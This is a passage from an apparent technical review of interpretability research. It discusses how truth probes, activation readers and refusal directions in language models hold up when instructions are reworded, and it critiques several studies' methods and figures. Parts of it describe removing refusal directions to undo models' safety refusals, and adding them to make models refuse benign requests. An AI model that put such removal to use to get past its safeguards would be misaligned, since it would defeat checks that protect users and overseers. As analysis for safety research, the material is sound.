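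As well as switching components off, Elhelo and colleagues copied in activations from a real prompt, which avoids artificial zeros. The copied activations restored 69 to 102 per cent of the lost accuracy in the intended format but little in the others. Their blanked-out prompts are themselves unusual, and the training penalty applied here too. The two interventions agree, which makes it less likely that zeroing caused the failed transfer, but this does not remove the bias towards format-specific components.

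## Probes and activation readers under changed instructions

A probe reads a property from a model's activations without changing them. Researchers can therefore keep the statements fixed, change the instruction around them and check whether the same direction in the activations still separates two kinds of statement.

### Truth directions with and without an instruction

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, ran this test on true and false statements. At each layer they took the activation *h* at the last token of the prompt, subtracted the training average μ and fitted a linear probe:

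$$P(\text{true}) = \sigma\big(w \cdot (h - \mu)\big).$$

The function σ turns the score into a probability, and the weight vector *w* is the truth direction at that layer.

The experiments used four instruction-tuned Llama and Gemma models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and nine tasks. Three tasks used simple facts, either stated directly ("The city of Paris is in France"), negated, or joined in pairs by "and". Three involved counting how many cities on a list are in a given country, and three were sums with one, two or three operations. Each task had 1,000 to 2,000 statements, half of them true. The main results are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers.

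The baseline template was the statement alone. Four other templates put a question before the statement and "Answer:" after it. The question was whether the statement was correct in one template, whether it was true or false in another, and whether the model could evaluate it in the other two.

Adding a question to the bare statement greatly changed the truth direction. In early and middle layers, the directions with and without "Is the following correct?" had a low cosine for every task and were almost orthogonal for simple facts. The cosine rose in the last layers for counting and arithmetic. Rewording the question changed the direction much less, and the directions from any two of the question templates had a high cosine.

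Control templates complicate this result. The table compares the direction from each template with the bare-statement direction.

| Text before the statement | Text after it | Cosine with the bare-statement direction |
|---|---|---|
| "Is the following correct?" | "Answer:" | Low |
| "Is the following correct?" | "Answer." | Almost the same as with the colon |
| "Is the following correct?" | Nothing | High |
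| "Read the following sentence." | "Answer:" | Low in most layers, but higher than with a question about truth |
| "Green table running bright." | "Answer:" | Low in most layers, but higher than with a question about truth |

The question alone hardly moved the direction, while the cue "Answer:" moved it even after a meaningless sentence. The direction moved most when both were present. Possibly the model has to produce a verdict only when the next token is the answer, so a probe at that position may detect the upcoming "yes" or "no" as well as the truth of the statement. All four question templates end in the same cue, which may explain part of their agreement. Poulis and colleagues did not compare questions with different endings across all the templates, so their evidence that rewording matters little applies to the text before the statement.

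### Direction and accuracy can disagree

A probe can still work under a new template even if its direction has a low cosine similarity with that of a probe trained on the new template. Suppose true statements have the activation (1, 1) and false ones (−1, −1). A probe that uses only the first number is orthogonal to one that uses only the second, but both classify every statement correctly.

Poulis and colleagues therefore also took probes trained on bare statements and tested them on activations from the "Is the following correct?" template. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and one near 0 means the probe almost always scores false statements above true ones.

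Probe performance on arithmetic fell but did not collapse. The largest drop was on single-operation sums at layer 12, where the probe reached only about 0.65 even on bare statements. Performance on plain and negated facts dropped sharply at particular layers. The counting tasks showed a large gap throughout, although in the last layers their directions were more similar than those for simple facts. Cosine similarity between directions is therefore a poor guide to how well a probe will work under a new instruction.

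The question also helped some probes generalise. At layer 25, a probe trained on single-operation sums had an average AUROC of 0.96 on simple facts when the prompts were bare statements, and 1.00 with a question. A probe trained on two-operation sums transferred weakly with bare statements but reached 0.96 with a question. Control sentences followed by "Answer:" did not produce this improvement, so the "Answer:" cue alone cannot explain it. In the Gemma models, the improvement was clearer for probes trained on counting, so the effect of the question also depends on the model.

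### Are truth directions more consistent in more capable models?

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, varied the statements rather than the instruction. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics, such as cities and chemical symbols, and tested the probes on negated versions of those statements. A probe passed on a topic if its AUROC exceeded 0.5.

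| Model | Topics passed, out of six |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruct | 6 |

Bao and colleagues conclude that more capable models represent truth more consistently. The trend is clear, but the threshold is very low, so barely passing it is weak evidence of a shared truth direction. In a separate control, they trained and tested four kinds of probe on a model with random weights, and the AUROC ranged from 0.50 to 0.58.

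The choice of layer may also affect these results. Bao and colleagues used one layer per model, chosen because true and false statements were furthest apart there relative to the spread within each group. This was layer 12 for Llama-3.1-8B and layer 13 for its instruct version. Poulis and colleagues tested every layer of the instruct version with a probe trained on plain facts. From layers 4 to 10, the probe almost always ranked false negated statements above true ones, but it worked well on negated statements from the middle layers onwards. At layer 12, a direction that reverses under negation and one that does not each explained about a third of the truth-related variation. A failure on negated statements at layer 12 or 13 may therefore be specific to that layer rather than true of the whole model.

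Bao and colleagues also found that probes trained on statements worked on pairs of questions and answers. Adding worked examples to the prompt generally improved the ranking, and making three of the five examples wrong had almost no further effect. Either of two differences could explain why these probes seem more robust than those of Poulis and colleagues, who found drops after adding a question. First, the prompts of Bao and colleagues end with the proposed answer, so the probe reads the activations at the end of the content to be judged, much as in the control that left out "Answer:". Second, Bao and colleagues trained their probes on affirmative and negated statements on all six topics, whereas Poulis and colleagues trained each probe on a single task.

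### The shift that a prompt causes

A third study, *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (Cheng and Kriegeskorte, 2026), measures how the activations for the same content change between two prompts. The researchers gave models a set of texts or images under prompt A and then prompt B, and fitted maps that predict the activations under B from those under A. They tested the maps on texts or images left out of the fitting. The simplest map, a translation, adds the same vector to every activation. More flexible maps also rotate, rescale or mix the dimensions.

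The score for a map *f* is the share of the change that it predicts:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \lVert x_i^B - f(x_i^A)\rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert x_i^B - x_i^A\rVert^2}.$$

Here *x<sub>i</sub><sup>A</sup>* and *x<sub>i</sub><sup>B</sup>* are the activations for item *i* under the two prompts. Across six models, translation accounted for the largest share of the change.

They tested rewording in two of the models. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, prompt A asked for the topic of a story and prompt B for its emotion. They fitted the maps with three paraphrases of B and scored the maps on the activations from the original B. The scores closely followed those of maps fitted with the original B, except in the earliest layers. For LLaVA-OneVision-7B, which answers questions about images, A asked about the scene and B about the artistic style. In this model, the scores came close to those of maps fitted with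 the original B mainly in deeper layers.

A small drop in this score can hide a noticeable difference between wordings, because the formula squares distances. For a translation, using a paraphrase B′ instead of B lowers *R*² by about

$$\frac{\lVert \bar{x}^{B} - \bar{x}^{B'}\rVert^2}{\text{mean}_i\, \lVert x_i^B - x_i^A\rVert^2},$$

where the bars mark averages over items. If the averages under the two wordings are a fifth as far apart as the typical distance between activations under A and B, the score falls by only 0.04. The result therefore supports the claim that rewording the emotion question matters much less than switching from topic to emotion, but a modest effect of wording could still exist.

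The fitted change was more sensitive to new content. In Llama, the translation fitted on emotional stories explained much less of the change in deeper layers when the researchers applied it to passages written in different styles. Transfer from those passages to the emotional stories was better.

### Do the three studies conflict?

The studies' results are compatible because they measure different things. Cheng and Kriegeskorte measure how far a prompt moves all the activations, whereas a truth direction describes how the activations for true and false statements differ under one prompt. If an instruction added the same vector *b* to every activation, that difference would stay the same, however long *b* was.

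A pure translation could not lower a probe's AUROC either, because it adds *w* · *b* to every score and leaves the ranking of the statements unchanged. The drops that Poulis and colleagues found must therefore come from changes beyond a translation. Cheng and Kriegeskorte also found such changes with other prompts, where matching the arrangement of the activations under the target prompt required mixing dimensions as well as shifting the average.

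Bao and colleagues test whether one truth direction works for both affirmative and negated statements, without adding an instruction to evaluate the content. A model could pass that test and still have a different truth direction after "Answer:".

In the two studies that reworded an instruction, rewording had a smaller effect than adding an instruction or changing the task it specified. Feldhus and colleagues likewise found that rewording an instruction had a modest effect on grading circuits. But the evidence from activations covers few paraphrases and mostly models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and both studies present it mainly as curves and heatmaps, without a split-half comparison.

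### Tools that answer questions about activations

Some newer tools replace the probe with a second language model, the reader, which receives activations from the target model and answers questions about them in words. Patchscopes inserts the activation of a single token into the reader's prompt and needs no training when the two models are the same. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) inserts the activations of all tokens at one layer into a reader trained to answer questions about them.

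With these tools, researchers have to word the question to the reader as well as the prompt to the target. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested both tools on six kinds of question, including the currency of a country, the country a dish comes from and the company behind a product. They kept the target's activations fixed at layer 15 and tried four similar wordings of each question. They counted an answer as correct if the expected word appeared in the first 20 tokens.

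On average, accuracy fell by 0.044 for LIT and 0.014 for Patchscopes. Patchscopes had the smaller drop, but it also started from a lower accuracy. In other tests at the same layer, Patchscopes averaged about 0.10 to 0.12 and LIT more than 0.6. If the same baselines apply here, Patchscopes lost 12 to 15 per cent of its accuracy and LIT about 7 per cent.

Changes on some single tasks were much larger than the averages. One wording of the question about dishes lowered accuracy by as much as 60 per cent. It asked for "the birthplace" of the dish, an odd phrase for food that might prompt the name of a city or region, but only the country counted as correct. Part of the drop may therefore reflect a change in meaning.

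Li and colleagues also added distracting text that suggested a wrong answer. This lowered accuracy much more than the similar wordings did, especially for LIT. In one example, the activations came from a text about a New Zealand coin. LIT correctly answered "New Zealand dollar" when the question tentatively suggested the forint, but answered "shekel" when the question stated that the currency must be the shekel. Patchscopes' accuracy changed much less on average, but again it was already low.

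A stable answer can also be misleading, because the activation reader may be able to produce it without using the activations. When Li and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the original text and the question but no activations, its average accuracy was 0.64, the same as LIT's.

To separate the two sources of knowledge, they trained the target model on biographies of invented people. In one version, they shuffled the details so that people no longer came from the countries their names suggested. Mohammad Aziz, for instance, came from France instead of Pakistan. When LIT was asked for a person's country, 3 per cent of its answers matched what the target had learned and 94 per cent matched the unshuffled data. In another version, the names, countries and foods were all invented. The target could recall 50 to 92 per cent of these facts, depending on the attribute, but both readers scored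 zero.

The activations may not have contained the facts. They came from the sentence "My name is" followed by the name, and the target may not yet have retrieved the person's country or favourite food. In a later version with up to ten possible answers per attribute, a linear probe on the target's activations was right only 18 to 38 per cent of the time, so the information was probably weak at that point. This could explain the zeros, but a reader that answers from the name when it cannot find the fact is still unreliable. It would give the same answer under many wordings, and researchers would learn nothing about the target from it.

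### Why accurate reading does not show use

The example with activations (1, 1) and (−1, −1) also shows why an accurate probe may read something the model does not use. Suppose the rest of the model uses only the first number. A probe on the second number is still perfectly accurate, but setting that number to zero does not change the output.

In a real network, too, a small step along a perfect probe's direction *w* can leave the output measure *M* almost unchanged. Under the gradient estimate that attribution patching uses, the change in *M* is proportional to ∇*M* · *w*. Probe training makes *w* good at separating the examples but doesn't constrain ∇*M*, so this product can be close to zero.

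Poulis and colleagues did not analyse the models' outputs, and Bao and colleagues note that they did not test whether models use the truth directions they found. Marks and Tegmark had earlier found strong causal effects for truth directions computed as a difference in means, so whether a model uses the direction remains an open question for each new probe. A probe can be useful even if the model does not use its direction. Bao and colleagues raised accuracy from 55 to 64 per cent by keeping only the answers from Llama-3.1-8B that a probe classified as true, a method that requires only that the probe's score be related to correctness.

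Cheng and Kriegeskorte did test causal use, by replacing the activation at the last token under prompt A with the one their map predicted for prompt B and letting the model continue. In one example, they showed LLaVA-OneVision a photograph and asked for the capital of France, and it answered "Paris". After they applied a translation (adding a fixed vector to the activation) towards the question "How many people are in this image?", it answered "two" for almost every photograph shown in the paper. Maps that also rotated and rescaled the activations usually produced the same count as real activations from the counting prompt. The translation therefore changed the kind of answer, while the count for a particular image depended on the rotation and rescaling.

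However, their paraphrase test measured only how well the maps predicted activations. They did not insert a map fitted with one wording and check whether it produced the behaviour requested by another wording. The evidence for stability under rewording therefore applies only to reading activations, even in the study that also includes interventions.

A probe's accuracy can change across prompt wordings independently of which heads cause the behaviour. In the experiments of Opiełka and colleagues, a new question format changed the outputs of the influential heads more than it changed which heads were influential, so a probe trained on one format might have failed on the other even though the location stayed the same. A probe for harmful or politically sensitive content could also stay accurate under every wording even if different heads turned that information into a refusal. A transfer test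 that removes the probe's direction, instead of only reading it, would distinguish these cases.

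## Refusal directions compared across types of refusal

Studies of refusal directions usually include interventions, so they can show more than probes can. Arditi and colleagues argued in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) that one such direction controls whether a chat model refuses.

That claim rested on a narrow set of prompts. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, which reuses the data, lists AdvBench, MaliciousInstruct and TDC2023 as the sources of harmful instructions and Alpaca as the source of harmless ones. The direction was therefore derived only from refusals of harmful requests.

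### Eleven sets of refusals

Joad and colleagues tested the claim on other types of refusal by computing 11 directions, one for each of 11 sets of prompts from four existing collections. Seven sets concern safety and content policy: general harm from WildGuardMix, safety requests from CoCoNot, four groups from SORRY-Bench (hate speech, crimes, inappropriate topics and professional advice), and prompts from XSTest. The other four, also from CoCoNot, cover requests that treat the model as a person, ask for something it cannot do, are incomplete, or have no definite answer.

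The researchers call the XSTest set "over-refusal", but according to their appendix it compares XSTest's unsafe prompts with its safe ones, so it yields another harm direction.

Each direction is a difference in means between 32 prompts that call for a refusal and 32 benign ones. The experiments used chat-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B. The table summarises the cosines between directions in Gemma, with averages calculated from the published matrix.

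| Pairs of directions | Average cosine | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Both from the seven policy sets | 0.71 | 0.39 to 0.92 |
| Both from the other four sets | 0.64 | 0.46 to 0.80 |
| One from each group | 0.42 | −0.06 to 0.72 |

Many pairs of directions have a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6. The directions for hate speech and crimes are almost parallel, while those for incomplete requests and XSTest are almost orthogonal. Joad and colleagues conclude that different types of refusal have distinct directions, which form two broad clusters.

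Sampling noise does not explain the differences. When the researchers redrew the 32 prompts on each side from the same category, the resulting directions had average cosines between 0.96 and 0.99. These values are equivalent to a split-half ceiling, but they are slightly too high for the smallest categories because the samples overlap. With only 50 hate-speech prompts, for example, any two samples of 32 share at least 14.

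### Strengthening and removing a direction

Joad and colleagues then added each direction to the activations and counted how often the models refused harmful and benign prompts. At the strengths used for their main results, almost every direction made the models refuse almost everything. Gemma refused 92 to 100 per cent of harmful prompts and 93 to 100 per cent of benign ones. The researchers describe the 11 directions as one control knob.

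Two directions that both push the refusal rate to its limit will look alike even if they differ in other ways, so the weaker settings matter more. The table gives the percentage of prompts that Gemma refused at four steering strengths.

| Strength | Harmful prompts, policy directions | Benign prompts, policy directions | Harmful prompts, other directions | Benign prompts, other directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
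| 10 | 93–97 | 21–29 | 89–95 | 20–24 |
| 30 | 95–99 | 56–82 | 91–96 | 38–40 |
| 60 | 99–100 | 96–100 | 94–100 | 47–71 |
| 100 | 100 | 98–100 | 98–100 | 88–97 |

The policy directions need less strength to make Gemma refuse benign prompts. This is compatible with all the directions having the same effect on refusal, but some having more of it at a given strength. However, the model already refused about nine in ten harmful prompts at the weakest setting, which leaves little room to see differences in the trade-off between refusing harmful prompts and refusing benign ones. The figures also fit badly with the paper's description of the test, which puts both refusal rates at 50 per cent before any steering. Strengthening refusal should not cut benign refusals by more than half, so this table may come from a different set of prompts.

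The directions differed more in the reasons the model gave for refusing. A language model sorted Gemma's replies to 25 harmful prompts per direction. Under the directions for unsupported requests and for requests that treat the model as a person, every refusal cited the model's limits. Under the direction for incomplete requests, 76 per cent cited an unclear request. Most refusals under the policy directions cited safety or ethics. The pattern was weaker in the other two models. In both, safety was the most common reason under the direction for requests that treat the model as a person.

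Removing a direction tests whether refusals depend on it. Joad and colleagues removed a direction computed from safety prompts, then retested Gemma on requests of each type that it had refused. Gemma still refused between 0 and 15 per cent of the requests in the seven policy sets, compared with 34 to 45 per cent in the four non-safety sets. The non-safety refusals evidently depend partly on something else, but removing the safety direction eliminated more than half of them. Llama and Qwen have no such before-and-after comparison, because the researchers chose test prompts that Gemma had refused.

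The effect of removing a direction also depended heavily on the prompts used to compute it. In a test that pooled all types of refusal, removing any one of the 11 directions undid at most 14 per cent of Gemma's refusals. Removing the WildGuardMix direction undid 2 per cent, but removing another direction, computed from 32 harmful prompts in the same collection but selected differently, undid 76 per cent. Random samples from WildGuardMix gave directions with an average cosine similarity of 0.98, so either the selection changed the direction far more than sampling does, or a small change in the direction had a large effect.

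The same test is relevant to the argument for a shared component. In their main results, Joad and colleagues report that removing a direction built from a mixture of all 11 types undid 70 to 87 per cent of refusals in the three models, but their appendix gives averages of only 27 to 46 per cent for such mixtures. The higher figures match those for other selections of prompts, one of them entirely from WildGuardMix. The surviving refusals in Gemma are better evidence of partial sharing than these figures.

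### A shared core of features

To explain why distinct directions have similar effects, Joad and colleagues examined sparse-autoencoder features. For each of the 11 prompt sets, they ranked Gemma's 16,384 features at a given layer by how much more often each was active on refused prompts than on benign prompts that the model answered, and kept the top 1,000. At each of the three layers they studied, between 878 and 893 features were on all 11 lists. They call these shared features a reusable core of refusal features. The remaining features appeared to be linked to particular topics or styles of refusal.

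This core may be smaller than it looks. A sparse autoencoder activates few features on any one token, so fewer than 1,000 features may be more active on the refused prompts. The rest of each list would then be features that show no difference, and if the software always breaks ties in the same order, the same ones would appear on every list. The overlap among the top ten features would be more informative. Adding the average direction of those ten raised refusal rates much more reliably than adding random features did, so at least some of the ten are relevant.

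The meaning of the shared features is also unclear. A language model labelled one of them as requests for harmful public messages when given examples from all four collections, but as requests for unsupported media when given only CoCoNot examples. The feature may respond to something both kinds of request share, such as an instruction to produce a particular piece of content.

### What the comparison prompts add to a direction

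Except for XSTest, all the sets share one pool of benign prompts from WildGuardMix. This arrangement ensures that any difference between two directions comes from the prompts that call for a refusal, but those prompts differ in more than the type of refusal. If an average activation were simply a sum of parts, the direction for set *A* would be

$$r_A = (\text{refusal}_A - \text{refusal}_B) + (\text{topic}_A - \text{topic}_B) + (\text{style}_A - \text{style}_B),$$

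where *B* is the benign pool. Changing *A* from hate speech to incomplete requests changes all three terms, and the cosine does not show which of them made the directions differ.

The shared pool can also make two directions look more alike than they are. If the averages for two refusal sets and the benign pool are all equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle. Both directions start at the benign corner, so the angle between them is 60 degrees and their cosine is 0.5. Two sets with nothing special in common could therefore produce the typical values of 0.4 to 0.6. Compared with this baseline of 0.5, the policy directions still resemble one another, and so do the other four, but the average cosine of 0.42 between the groups suggests no particular similarity.

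The source of the prompts appears to affect the cosines in the matrix. The WildGuardMix and XSTest directions each compare harmful and benign prompts from the same collection, so the collection's style largely cancels out. Their average cosine with the four non-policy directions is 0.18. The other five policy directions compare prompts from one collection with benign prompts from another, and their average cosine with the same four is 0.51. Part of that similarity may come from differences, such as length or phrasing, between the CoCoNot and SORRY-Bench prompts and the benign WildGuardMix prompts. The collection does not explain all of the similarity, since the direction from CoCoNot's safety set clearly groups with the policy directions.

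In the first of two checks on the role of topic, Joad and colleagues used a language model to label the subject of every prompt, then grouped the labels into 18 domains. Each of the 11 refusal sets covered many domains, and all included politics and law. They conclude that subject matter alone cannot explain the differences between directions. This seems right, but a difference in means depends on the proportion of each topic in a set. If technology accounts for 30 per cent of one set and 5 per cent of another, it still affects the comparison.

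In the second check, a language model rewrote the 32 prompts used to compute a direction so that they kept their topic but were likely to elicit another type of refusal. The researchers recomputed the direction from the new prompts, added it to Gemma's activations and sorted the replies to 50 harmful prompts by the reason given for refusing.

| Original prompts | Rewritten to invite | Replies with that reason, no steering | Replies with that reason, new direction |
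|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Refusal for lack of ability | 6 | 26 |
| Safety | Refusal as unclear | 14 | 11 |
| Safety | Refusal for unsupported media | 6 | 5 |
| Unclear | Safety refusal | 26 | 33 |
| Beyond the model's ability | Safety refusal | 26 | 31 |
| Unsupported media | Safety refusal | 26 | 30 |

Only the first rewriting had a large effect compared with the unsteered model, which is an awkward baseline for testing whether the rewritten prompts give a different direction from the originals. In the earlier test on 25 prompts, the original direction for unsupported requests led Gemma to cite its limits in every refusal. A rebuilt direction that produces 30 safety refusals out of 50 may therefore differ from the original more than the rise from 26 to 30 suggests. The experiment shows that the type of refusal can affect a direction when the topic stays the same, but it does not measure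 how much of the original cosines came from topic or style.

### Matched prompts for two types of refusal

A better way to deal with the confound is to give each type of refusal its own closely matched comparison prompts. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, did this with 213 sets of four questions on 20 topics. In one example, all four questions ask how to find a phone number:

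- for a character in a made-up novel, which the model should refuse because there is no such number;
- for a named neighbour, which it should refuse for privacy;
- for the Library of Congress, the answerable version of the first question;
- for the management office of the user's building, the harmless version of the second.

The researchers computed a knowledge direction and a safety direction,

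$$d^{K} = \text{mean}_i\,[h(\text{unknowable}_i) - h(\text{answerable}_i)], \qquad d^{S} = \text{mean}_i\,[h(\text{unsafe}_i) - h(\text{harmless}_i)],$$

where *h* is the activation at the last token of the prompt. The topic and the sentence pattern are nearly the same on both sides of each subtraction, so they should mostly cancel. Unlike the directions that Joad and colleagues compared, these two do not share their comparison prompts, so the baseline of 0.5 does not apply.

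Son and colleagues used chat versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They also trained a second version of each, first on knowledge refusals and then on safety refusals, so that the three new versions had the same recent training in both. They kept only question sets on which all six models refused and answered as intended.

They also trained probes to separate refused questions from their controls within one type of refusal, then tested them on the other type. The table gives the cosine between the two directions and the probes' accuracy, both at the layer where the cosine is highest.

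| Model | Cosine | Safety probe on safety | Safety probe on knowledge | Knowledge probe on knowledge | Knowledge probe on safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.59 |
| Llama, retrained | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| Qwen | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.58 |
| Qwen, retrained | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Gemma | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.59 |
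| Gemma, retrained | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.60 |

The cosines are higher than most of those Joad and colleagues found between policy and non-policy refusals, even in the same Gemma model. This suggests that differences in topic and style made the types of refusal look further apart in the unmatched data, but the comparison is inconclusive because the two studies cover different types of refusal and Son and colleagues chose the layer with the highest cosine.

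Matching can also add to the similarity between the directions. In the phone-number example, both edits replace a person with an institution, so both directions include that change. Such edits were probably common, since the instructions for writing the controls recommended public institutions for both types. Son and colleagues repeated the analysis in Qwen3.5-9B with 125 sets of questions derived from XSTest and found a cosine of 0.76, compared with 0.78 for the original questions. The result therefore doesn't depend on one set of questions, but the second set might contain the same kind of edit.

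The probes transferred well from safety to knowledge and poorly in the other direction. This asymmetry remained after adjusting for how well each probe did on its own type. Measured as performance above the chance level of 0.5, safety probes reached 66 to 80 per cent of the knowledge probes' performance on knowledge questions, while knowledge probes reached only 24 to 39 per cent of the safety probes' performance on safety questions. The asymmetry also appeared in two newer models, in models retrained in the reverse order, and with the XSTest questions.

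Son and colleagues infer that safety refusals rely more heavily on a component that both types of refusal share. A simpler possibility is that the probes detect what kinds of people and organisations the questions mention. The unanswerable questions mention invented ones, so a knowledge probe can do very well by detecting them, but that doesn't help with questions about real neighbours. A safety probe might learn to tell private people from institutions, which would also work on many of the knowledge questions.

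Accuracy also depends on the probe's cut-off. If all the safety questions score higher than the knowledge questions, a cut-off chosen on knowledge questions could put nearly all the safety questions on the same side. Accuracy would then be close to 0.5 even if the probe ranked every unsafe question above every harmless one. AUROC doesn't depend on the cut-off, so it would show whether this happened.

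Son and colleagues use the same data to propose that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies the reason. They took the part of the final-layer knowledge direction that the safety direction does not share, and measured how far each type of refusal moved the activations along it. The two types separated sharply only in the last layers. When they translated the directions into vocabulary, the shared part mapped to words such as "sorry", while the difference between the two directions separated words such as "presently" from words such as "illegal" and "privacy".

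It is less certain when the difference between the two types of refusal arises than what it represents. Activations tend to grow with depth, so an unscaled difference can look small in early layers for that reason alone. The two directions are most alike at a layer between a quarter and half of the way through the network, and they already differ there. The model may therefore represent the reason for refusing well before it starts to choose the words.

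### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

The token at which researchers read the activations affects whether harm refusals appear to have one direction or several. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* compares activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the template, just before the reply, in Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B.

The informative prompts were those the models handled wrongly. At the end of the request, the activations were grouped by harmfulness. Harmful requests that a model answered were on average closer to harmful requests it refused, and harmless requests that it refused were closer to harmless ones it answered. At the end of the template, the activations were instead grouped by whether the model was going to refuse.

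The two positions also gave different directions, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.1 in Llama-2. To separate their effects, the researchers asked the models whether a request could cause harm and told them to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed answers from "No" to "Certainly". This would be expected if the model now treated the request as harmful, but not if it had merely become more likely to decline. Adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No".

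The researchers then computed separate directions for different categories of harm. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate and violence had an average cosine of 0.6 with those for other categories. The corresponding average for refusal directions was 0.89. If the researchers compared every category with the same harmless prompts, 0.6 is not far above the 0.5 expected if all the groups were equally far apart. With the same model and requests, researchers could therefore find support for many directions by reading activations at the end of the request, or for a single direction by reading them at the end of the template.

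Joad and colleagues computed a direction from benign requests that Gemma wrongly refused and benign requests that it answered. Its average cosine similarity with the direction for refused harmful requests was only about 0.10. We would expect the two directions to be more similar, because the readings came from the template just before the reply, where activations should reflect refusal more than harmfulness.

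The two studies used different models, prompts and tokens, which may explain the conflict. The direction for false refusals was also unreliable. A version based on 23 wrongly refused requests from XSTest had an average cosine similarity of 0.15 with versions from a larger pool of data. It is therefore uncertain whether false refusals share the direction that produces justified ones.

### Language and system prompts

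Changing the language of harmful requests affects the refusal direction much less than changing the type of refusal. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* uses the same harmful and harmless prompts in English and 13 machine translations. The researchers computed each direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, and found that directions from different languages were approximately parallel. Removing a direction computed from English, German, Chinese or Thai also strongly affected refusals in the other languages, across several model families.

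The design helps explain why the directions are so similar. Translation keeps the topic and type of request the same and changes the language of both the harmful and harmless prompts, so a shift that affects all text in that language cancels in the subtraction. When researchers instead replace harmful requests with incomplete ones and keep the same benign pool, the topic and type of request change on only one side of the subtraction, so the effects of those changes don't cancel.

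The evidence is limited for Yoruba, because the three models with reported baseline rates already complied with 57 to 83 per cent of harmful requests in that language, leaving little refusal to test. The researchers attribute the weaker refusals in some languages to poorer separation between harmful and harmless prompts. A model could therefore have a parallel refusal direction in a language and still rarely refuse in it. The claim that the direction is "universal" also applies only to refusals of harmful requests, because the data included no other type.

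There is less evidence on system prompts. The 2026 persona study computed its refusal direction under a single system prompt, so it cannot show whether other system prompts would give the same direction. A comparison like the one for languages would keep the requests fixed, recompute the direction under each system prompt, and test every direction under every system prompt.

### Whether one direction and many directions are rival claims

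Distinct directions can have the same effect when researchers add them but different effects when they remove them. Suppose a simple model adds two internal signals and refuses if the total exceeds 1.5.

| Request | Signal 1 | Signal 2 | Total | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 3 | 0.5 | 3.5 | Refuses |
| Incomplete | 0.5 | 3 | 3.5 | Refuses |
| Ordinary | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Answers |

The difference between harmful and ordinary requests is (2.5, 0), and the difference between incomplete and ordinary requests is (0, 2.5), so the two refusal directions are orthogonal. Increasing either signal by 1 makes the model refuse the ordinary request, so a researcher who only added directions would see what looks like a single control for refusal. Removing signal 1 makes the model answer the harmful request, but it still refuses the incomplete one.

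Gemma is somewhere between this model and one with a single signal, because removing a safety direction undid more than half of its non-safety refusals but not all of them. That result is evidence about what causes the refusals. Adding any of the 11 directions had similar effects, which shows that each can control refusal but gives little evidence of how many mechanisms there are, since any direction that affects the final decision can raise the refusal rate.

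On geometry, the studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Son and colleagues describe the component common to their two directions as dominant because each direction, scaled to length 1, has a projection of 0.92 to 0.95 on the line halfway between them. For two directions with cosine *c*, that projection is always

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+c}{2}},$$

so it adds nothing to the cosine. A cosine of 0.5, which Joad and colleagues treat as a sign of distinct directions, would give a projection of 0.87. By this standard, most of their distinct directions would have a dominant common component too.

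The studies conflict over the claim that one direction is necessary for refusal in general. The refusals that survived in Gemma count against it if "refusal" includes declining incomplete requests and requests beyond the model's abilities. For refusals of harm, the cross-lingual results support something close to the original claim, at least when researchers take their readings near the reply. Even there, the direction may not be the only one, since Joad and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wollschläger and colleagues that found several independent directions that can each mediate refusal.

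## Refusal heads, neurons and weights found with different prompt sets

Researchers can use a refusal direction to control refusals, but it does not identify the parts of the network that produce them. Several studies have searched for those parts among attention heads, neurons and individual weights, and have reached different conclusions about how much the result depends on the prompts.

### One attention head in three rankings

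Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, looked for the heads that turn the recognition of sensitive content into a refusal. Frank paired each sensitive prompt with a matched control, such as "What happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989?" with "What happened at the Berlin Wall in 1989?" Frank then used three measures to rank heads in Qwen3-8B, which has 1,152 heads.

- Output attribution measures how strongly a head's output pushes directly towards words of refusal and away from the start of the answer to the control. The score is the difference between the sensitive prompt and its control.
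- Directional intervention changes the part of a head's activation that lies along a direction for sensitive content. Frank subtracts five times that part, which reverses it and makes it four times as large.
- Activation swapping is patching between the two matched prompts, in both directions.

To score the two interventions, Frank lets the model answer the control prompt and measures how unlikely that same answer is after each prompt. Let *ℓ(p)* be the average negative log-probability per token of the answer after prompt *p*, with *s* the sensitive prompt and *c* the control. For a swap in head *h*, the scores are

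$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\ell(s) - \ell(s;\, h \leftarrow c)}{\ell(s) - \ell(c)}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{\ell(c;\, h \leftarrow s) - \ell(c)}{\ell(s) - \ell(c)},$$

with each difference averaged over all pairs before the division. Suppose *ℓ* is 3 after the sensitive prompt and 1 after the control. If giving the head its control activation lowers the 3 to 2.9, its necessity is 0.1/2, or 5 per cent.

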